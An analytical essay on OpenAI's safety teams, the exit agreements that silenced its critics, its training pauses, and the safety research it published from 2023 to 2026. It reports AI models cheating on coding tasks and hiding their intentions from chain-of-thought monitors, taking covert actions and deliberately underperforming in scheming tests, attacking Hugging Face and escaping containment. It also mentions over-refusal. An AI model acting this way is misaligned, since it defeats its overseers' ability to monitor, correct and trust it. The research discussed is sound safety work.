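Until May 2024, former employees who criticized OpenAI risked losing their vested shares under its exit agreements. According to Vox, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and people who signed could not mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed an agreement.

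Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated how many safety staff had left, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. His willingness to give up so much money is evidence that he believed his complaints, but not that his estimates were accurate.

After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. Friendly farewells from before these changes, such as Ilya Sutskever's, are therefore especially weak evidence of what the departing employees thought. Brundage's mild criticism that October is better evidence, since he no longer had the same reason to hold back.

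Employees faced other restrictions besides the promise not to criticize. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* examined an open letter that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about the risks of AI. They wanted AI companies to let employees raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public when nothing else had worked.

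Platformer complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about safety. But people bound by confidentiality cannot easily publish the details that would prove their case, so the signers may have had details they left out. The dismissed researchers faced the same difficulty in 2026, when they had to defend how they handled sensitive information without revealing any of it.

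### Shares, new jobs and the company's own interest

Xu reported that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted to require anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. These readers were partly mocking people who raise moral objections only after getting rich, but the information would be useful. Criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because they lose money if it lowers the share price. A critic who has sold everything has less to lose and can speak more freely. Robinson's holdings are not public.

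Former employees' later jobs may also have biased their accounts. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Andrea Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which benefits if customers and researchers think OpenAI is careless. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. But people who care most about safety would naturally choose employers they consider safer, so these moves don't show whether the complaints were true. Brundage started a nonprofit, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

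In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Salib found it implausible that Superalignment's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had exaggerated the danger to protect an obsolete department. He reasoned that they were skilled enough to move to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable, without leaving OpenAI. He also rejected the possibility that OpenAI had honestly changed its mind. He argued that a company that had regarded its work as a threat to humanity ten months earlier would be wildly irresponsible to disband the team, whatever it had learned since.

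Salib concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded. He is persuasive on their motives, but he did not consider the company's explanation that the work would continue inside research. That explanation may have been wrong or insincere, but he needed to rule it out before concluding that there were only two possibilities.

OpenAI's spokespeople also have a reason to make the company look both fast and safe, because it is preparing to sell shares. Its executives own shares too. Their statements may still be true, but general assurances of commitment to safety are weak evidence. Statements that outsiders can check, such as the dates of the pauses, are stronger evidence, and so are admissions that embarrass the company, such as its account of the update that made its model flatter users.

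Current employees' defenses of OpenAI also warrant caution because these employees depend on it for their jobs, though some of them may be right. Brockman and Altman defended the more integrated approach in 2024, and Chen did so in 2026. Candela moved to other jobs at OpenAI without publicly complaining about safety. But these statements and careers mainly show that people on good terms with the leadership saw no crisis.

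Pachocki's essay is more useful because he is OpenAI's chief scientist, stayed at the company, and called for rules that would bind it. The researchers OpenAI had just dismissed quoted with approval his statement that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction." Since he and they agree about this technical problem, it is very probably real. They may still disagree about whether OpenAI is organized well enough to deal with it.

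### What each side can claim from the pauses

OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence than any of these statements because they cost the company money and delayed its work. Supporters of integration can point out that the August pause came soon after the July merger. Research leaders who cared only about speed would not have left their largest training run on hold until the end of the month.

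Critics can reply that OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong. The August pause came after its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the company stopped its most advanced training in September after another model had escaped. Robinson would probably call this trial and error. On this view, a more independent safety team might have demanded better containment before the tests began.

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about the merger's effects, however. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, eleven days after the merger became public, so preparations for the test involved almost certainly began under the old structure, whose separate reporting lines did not prevent the attack.

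The September 20 escape is a fairer test of the new structure. By then, safety staff had been under Chen for more than two months, and OpenAI had already strengthened its research environments once. The new structure did not prevent the escape, but the company responded better, immediately stopping most of the work and keeping it stopped for eleven days.

The shelved launch of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the company's case more clearly. OpenAI found a problem in its own tests and held the model back before any customer could use it. The restrictions on the first Astra model in August also came before any known harm from it, though a published rule required them.

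Pressure from politicians, journalists and its own employees after the summer's incidents could also explain OpenAI's August slowdown. A company with a separate safety division might have paused just as quickly under that pressure. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026), Albergotti presented alarm at the power of the models as only one way to look at the slowdown.

A case where safety staff wanted to stop and research managers wanted to continue would be much better evidence. OpenAI's decision would show whether the safety staff had kept their influence after the merger or the critics' fear was justified. If OpenAI follows its September guidelines, it should have a record of such cases. It could publish how often someone has used the veto, and what happened next, without revealing anything about the models.

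## Published safety research before and after each reorganization

After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its published safety research shifted from supervising AI more capable than people to studying the behavior of its existing models. A new kind of model probably explains much of this shift. The number of papers changed less than their subject. Papers are public and dated, so outsiders can check them more easily than a promise to take safety seriously, but they appear well after the research is done.

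### What a list of papers can show

Researchers often publish months after they finish their experiments. Three papers based on Superalignment's work came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team. Comparing OpenAI's output just before and just after the dissolution by publication date alone could therefore make it look as if closing the team had led to more research.

Researchers usually credit a paper to the company where they did the work, so a paper may still count as OpenAI research after most of its authors have left.

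Companies don't publish all their safety research, so their publications show only part of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons for withholding research. It may help competitors make their models more capable, it may be useful to foreign governments, or the researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

A list of papers would include little of some teams' work, because most of the Preparedness team's results appeared in system cards and AGI Readiness mainly gave advice. Papers also don't show how much computing power OpenAI has put toward its 20% pledge.

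### Superalignment's research

*Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described much the same plan as the Superalignment team's, almost a year before OpenAI formed the team.

The team's main paper while it existed was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether people could supervise a model much smarter than themselves. No such model existed, so they used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels and, for comparison, another copy of the strong model on the correct answers.

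They measured success by the share of the gap between the weak and strong models that the flawed labels could close:

Performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

In an invented example, the weak model scores 60%. The strong model scores 90% after training on correct answers and 75% after training on the weak model's labels, so with those labels it recovers 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. If the strong model had copied all the weak model's mistakes, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

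When a model about as capable as GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its answers, which made it less likely to copy the weak model's errors. The methods worked much less well for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as it is trained. This is a serious weakness because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on those scores. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

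"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledged that a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. People may make different mistakes from a weak model, and a superhuman model may be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a weak model's. Human-level answers may also have been unusually easy to draw out of GPT-4. It had learned from a great deal of human writing, but a superhuman model will not have seen examples of superhuman work.

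The three papers of mid-2024 addressed other parts of the team's plan. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million patterns, some of which corresponded to recognizable concepts. The patterns left out so much that when the researchers rebuilt GPT-4's activity from them, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

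*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a model that wrote comments on faulty computer code. It was a form of scalable oversight because it helped people check another model's work. Reviewers preferred its comments to those of human contractors in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT sometimes invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

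The last of the three was *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner and colleagues. They found that training a model only to get math problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. So they also trained it to convince a smaller model that its correct solutions were correct, while a "sneaky" version tried to pass off wrong ones. People then found the honest solutions easier to check, though the model was somewhat less accurate than when trained only for correctness.

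### The turn to current models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which gave safety researchers something new to train and read.

In *Deliberative Alignment*, published that December, Guan and colleagues taught such models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trained them to think about the rules before answering. Earlier training had mostly left models to infer the rules from examples. The new models resisted more attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests. Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain, Andrea Vallone and Mia Glaese, who all led safety teams at OpenAI at some point, were among the paper's co-authors.

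In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that using one AI model to read another's chain of thought during training caught far more cheating on programming tasks than monitoring its actions alone. But when the researchers penalized suspicious thoughts, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so they advised developers against such penalties. Aleksander Madry co-wrote the paper, which supports OpenAI's 2024 statement that he would continue to work on safety after leaving Preparedness.

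Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues traced this effect partly to internal features associated with morally bad characters. Strengthening such a feature made a model behave worse, and a little more training on good examples largely reversed the misalignment. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, the method Superalignment had used on GPT-4. Tom Dupré la Tour worked on both papers.

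OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that summer and published their findings in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Such tests are useful even when neither company is neutral, because a competitor has a reason to look hard for faults.

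In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two reasoning models to consider rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as hiding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The actual improvement may be smaller, because the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and then behaved better. *When AIs Scheme* (2026), a review on a personal blog, called the study and OpenAI's accompanying post the most detailed experimental work on strategic deception by AI so far.

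### Honesty, monitoring and good character

Two papers from December 2025 continued this work on current models. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues had a model follow each answer with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so the model lost nothing by admitting it had cheated. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time on average.

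*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, examined how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. Monitors generally did better with the reasoning than without it, and longer reasoning tended to help. A leading machine learning conference accepted the paper, according to the references in *SIGMA* (2026), a later paper on alignment training. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), by outside researchers, cites both December papers.

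In early 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which was reassuring for anyone who relied on reading those chains. It also published a method for training models to prioritize trusted instructions over ones planted by an attacker. Another study that spring applied chain-of-thought monitoring to the coding agents OpenAI's staff used.

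Two studies from 2026 tested whether a company can give a model good character in general, rather than correct its faults one at a time. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues trained one copy of a model on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. A third copy received neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

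The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But in more realistic conversations, the copy trained on bad examples usually did about as well as the one trained on good examples, and neither did worse than the third copy. On longer tasks that required the model to act, the three averaged about the same. The researchers suspected that training on documents about misalignment, whether the examples were good or bad, had made the subject more prominent to the model.

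Three months later, a different method worked much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. Their model scored better than one trained with the same amount of computing power on 44 of 53 other safety and health tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 33 tests, with their model better on 30 and worse on three.

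To check that the model wasn't just learning material close to the tests, the researchers trained another version using only conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible programming tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the whole study because many of the tests were OpenAI's own, but the health experiment is good evidence that the training changed more than the model's medical answers.

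Akshay Jagadeesh worked on both studies. OpenAI's researchers kept trying to shape a model's character after the first study, and publishing it may save others from repeating the experiment. Its publication also shows that OpenAI let safety researchers publish at least some disappointing results, whereas Tom Cunningham had accused the company of holding back unwelcome findings in economics.

### Twelve works and their authors

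The table shows how many of each work's first three authors have since left OpenAI. These counts are minimums because researchers often change jobs without an announcement. OpenAI credited the first two works to Superalignment. The teams listed for the later works are mostly inferred from their authors' jobs.

| Date | Work | Team | Question | First three authors who have left (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
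| Dec. 2023 | Weak-to-strong generalization | Superalignment | Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model? | 3 |
| June 2024 | Concepts in GPT-4 | Superalignment | What is going on inside a large model? | 0 |
| June 2024 | CriticGPT | Superalignment | Can AI help people find errors they would miss? | 0 |
| July 2024 | Prover-verifier games | Superalignment | Can a model make its work easier to check? | 1 |
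| Dec. 2024 | Deliberative alignment | Safety Systems and Alignment | Can a model reason about safety rules? | 0 |
| Mar. 2025 | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Research, with former Superalignment staff | Does a model's reasoning reveal cheating? | 0 |
| June 2025 | Emergent misalignment | Interpretability and safety researchers | Why does narrow bad training spread? | 0 |
| Sept. 2025 | Anti-scheming training | Alignment, with Apollo Research | Can training reduce covert actions? | 1 |
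| Dec. 2025 | Confessions | Alignment | Will a model admit misbehavior? | 0 |
| Dec. 2025 | Monitoring monitorability | Alignment and research | How useful is a model's reasoning to a monitor? | 0 |
| Mar. 2026 | Alignment midtraining | Alignment | Do stories about good AI improve a model? | 1 |
| June 2026 | Beneficial traits | Safety Systems and health researchers | Does rewarding good character carry over? | 0 |

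Three of the four Superalignment works study how to supervise or check models whose work people may struggle to judge. Most of the eight later works study faults that researchers could already provoke in existing models, such as cheating, deception and unsafe answers. None of these eight repeats the weak-to-strong experiment or tests a complete method for aligning a superintelligence.

The research changed less than the titles suggest. Reading a model's reasoning is another way to supervise a system whose work is too long or difficult to check directly. Three of the ten primary authors on the weak-to-strong paper, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, also went on to work on chain-of-thought monitoring or confessions.

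At least five of those ten have left. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu had left by that August. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, also coauthors, left too. Author turnover looks lower for the later works partly because less time has passed since they came out. Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research when the anti-scheming study came out and joined OpenAI afterward. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers: Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who coauthored the confessions paper.

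Part of Superalignment's research plan seems to have survived at OpenAI without the team. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company listed "Automating Alignment", which had been Superalignment's central goal, among the projects and subteams under Heidecke and Glaese. But some of the best public evidence on automated alignment now comes from Anthropic, where Kirchner went. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents working there as alignment researchers had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

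### The alignment research blog

In December 2025, OpenAI started a blog for alignment research that was too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. The opening post, *Hello World*, compared the blog to a lab notebook and promised work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published." The midtraining study appeared there.

OpenAI needed an alignment research blog because much of its safety research was too short or informal for the company's main blog, according to Bashkansky (2025) in *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*. Bashkansky, who joined the Alignment team that January, found more safety research than expected. This insider account is evidence that published papers understated the amount of work. It also means that an increase in publications after 2025 could come from a lower bar for publishing rather than more research.

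Some readers objected that the opening post assumed OpenAI would build AI capable of improving itself, when a safety team ought to ask whether anyone can build it safely. Bashkansky's team replied that OpenAI should not build such AI if it cannot do so safely, and added a note to the post. Another OpenAI safety researcher argued that the best way to find out whether it can be safe is to study a particular approach as it develops, and to present the evidence if attempts to fix its problems fail. This is close to the trial and error that David Robinson later criticized.

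OpenAI says people from across the company can write for its *Alignment Research Blog*, so the blog could continue through changes in the safety teams, as it did in July 2026. By November, its front page featured a method for choosing the conversations most useful for safety tests and an essay by Jakub Pachocki calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

### Outside counts and ratings

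The *AI Safety Index* has the most useful independent count of published safety research. It includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI, and excludes system cards and papers about hallucinations. Its 2026 figures end on May 31.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 9% |
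| 2024 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 35% |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 24% |
| 2026, to May 31 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 25% |

OpenAI kept publishing safety research after Superalignment ended. It published 12 works in 2024, nine in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026, a pace that would match the 2024 total over a full year. The drop in 2025 may be partly due to timing. If the 2024 figure includes Superalignment's three papers from that summer, OpenAI published nine others that year, the same number as in 2025.

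But Anthropic's count nearly doubled in 2025, while OpenAI's did not grow. Twelve papers a year comes to about seven per thousand employees at OpenAI's October 2024 size, but fewer than three at its July 2026 size. Many of the new employees must have had commercial jobs, so this doesn't mean that each safety researcher published less, but it does suggest that published safety research has not kept up with the company's growth.

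The count started as a spreadsheet by Zach Stein-Perlman, who acknowledged in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that it was inconsistent about what it included and mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers. It could therefore miss studies like the one with Apollo. Stein-Perlman had hoped to have experts score each paper for quality but gave up, expecting too few volunteers, so the count gives minor and major papers equal weight.

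Paper counts also depend heavily on the definition used. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much broader definition, covered five companies and six universities over a longer period, and counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tried to measure safety's share of what each company publishes. An AI model classified 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025 by title, and a statistical model estimated that the share about safety was rising. The result is a weak guide to OpenAI's priorities because companies don't publish most of their research on making models more capable, which can make safety seem a larger share of their work than it is. Readers also pointed out that the study missed posts that Anthropic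 published only on its alignment blog, including its report on the exchange of tests with OpenAI. Finke considered the *AI Safety Index* a much better version of the exercise.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works to reduce large-scale AI risks, also asked outside experts to grade the companies. OpenAI got a D+ for "existential safety," which covers its strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its published research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic got the same grade with 46 papers to OpenAI's 28, so the number of papers evidently did not determine the grade. The reviewers found that no company had a credible plan. One reviewer dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring, the subject of much of OpenAI's recent work, as untrustworthy.

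The grade is based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI merged safety and research. It is a judgment of OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI, so it can't show whether any reorganization made the research better or worse.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The arrival of reasoning models may explain the change in subject better than the end of Superalignment does. Before September 2024, OpenAI had no product with a long chain of thought to monitor. Researchers elsewhere turned to the same subject, including at Anthropic, which had not dissolved its alignment team. Leike and John Schulman, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic paper on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers.

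The shift involved more than one method. Of the 80 papers Delaney and colleagues examined, 39% were about improving human feedback, only one was about deliberately creating misaligned models to study, and none was about controlling a model that might be misaligned. All three companies had done almost no work on the last two subjects, so there was plenty of room for new research. More capable models also made such experiments easier, since a model has to be able to deceive or cheat before anyone can study how it does so.

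New staff brought their own research interests. Korbak and Balesni had worked on AI safety elsewhere before joining OpenAI, and OpenAI's health researchers contributed the medical tests that the beneficial-traits study used. Some research has also moved outside OpenAI. In February 2026, the company committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. A count of OpenAI's own work may omit papers the fund supports.

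The use of AI in research makes recent paper counts harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If safety researchers got a similar benefit, the number of papers could stay steady even as human effort fell. A steady count could also mean that more of the work was going into internal tools and tests. For example, after its long-running model's failures in July, OpenAI built monitoring that follows a model through a whole task, which protects its staff even if no one publishes a paper about it.

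The reorganization probably still had some effect of its own. Reasoning models explain why OpenAI started studying chains of thought, but not why weak-to-strong research became less prominent. The problem of supervising a smarter model remained, and OpenAI's growth should have made it easier to do both kinds of research. But without Superalignment's mandate, researchers had less reason to choose that problem over easier experiments on current products, and several of the people who knew the work best had left.

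It is too early to judge the July 2026 merger in the same way. The beneficial-traits paper came out a month before it, and most papers based on work that began afterward will probably appear in 2027. The nine newest items on OpenAI's safety news page in mid-November were mostly system cards, policy updates and reports on misuse. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, an account of the company's monitoring, was the closest to alignment research. At the start of December, OpenAI's latest publications were mainly about new models, science and engineering, and again included one on monitoring. The company had spent the fall repairing its controls after several incidents. That work would have kept many of the same researchers busy under any structure.
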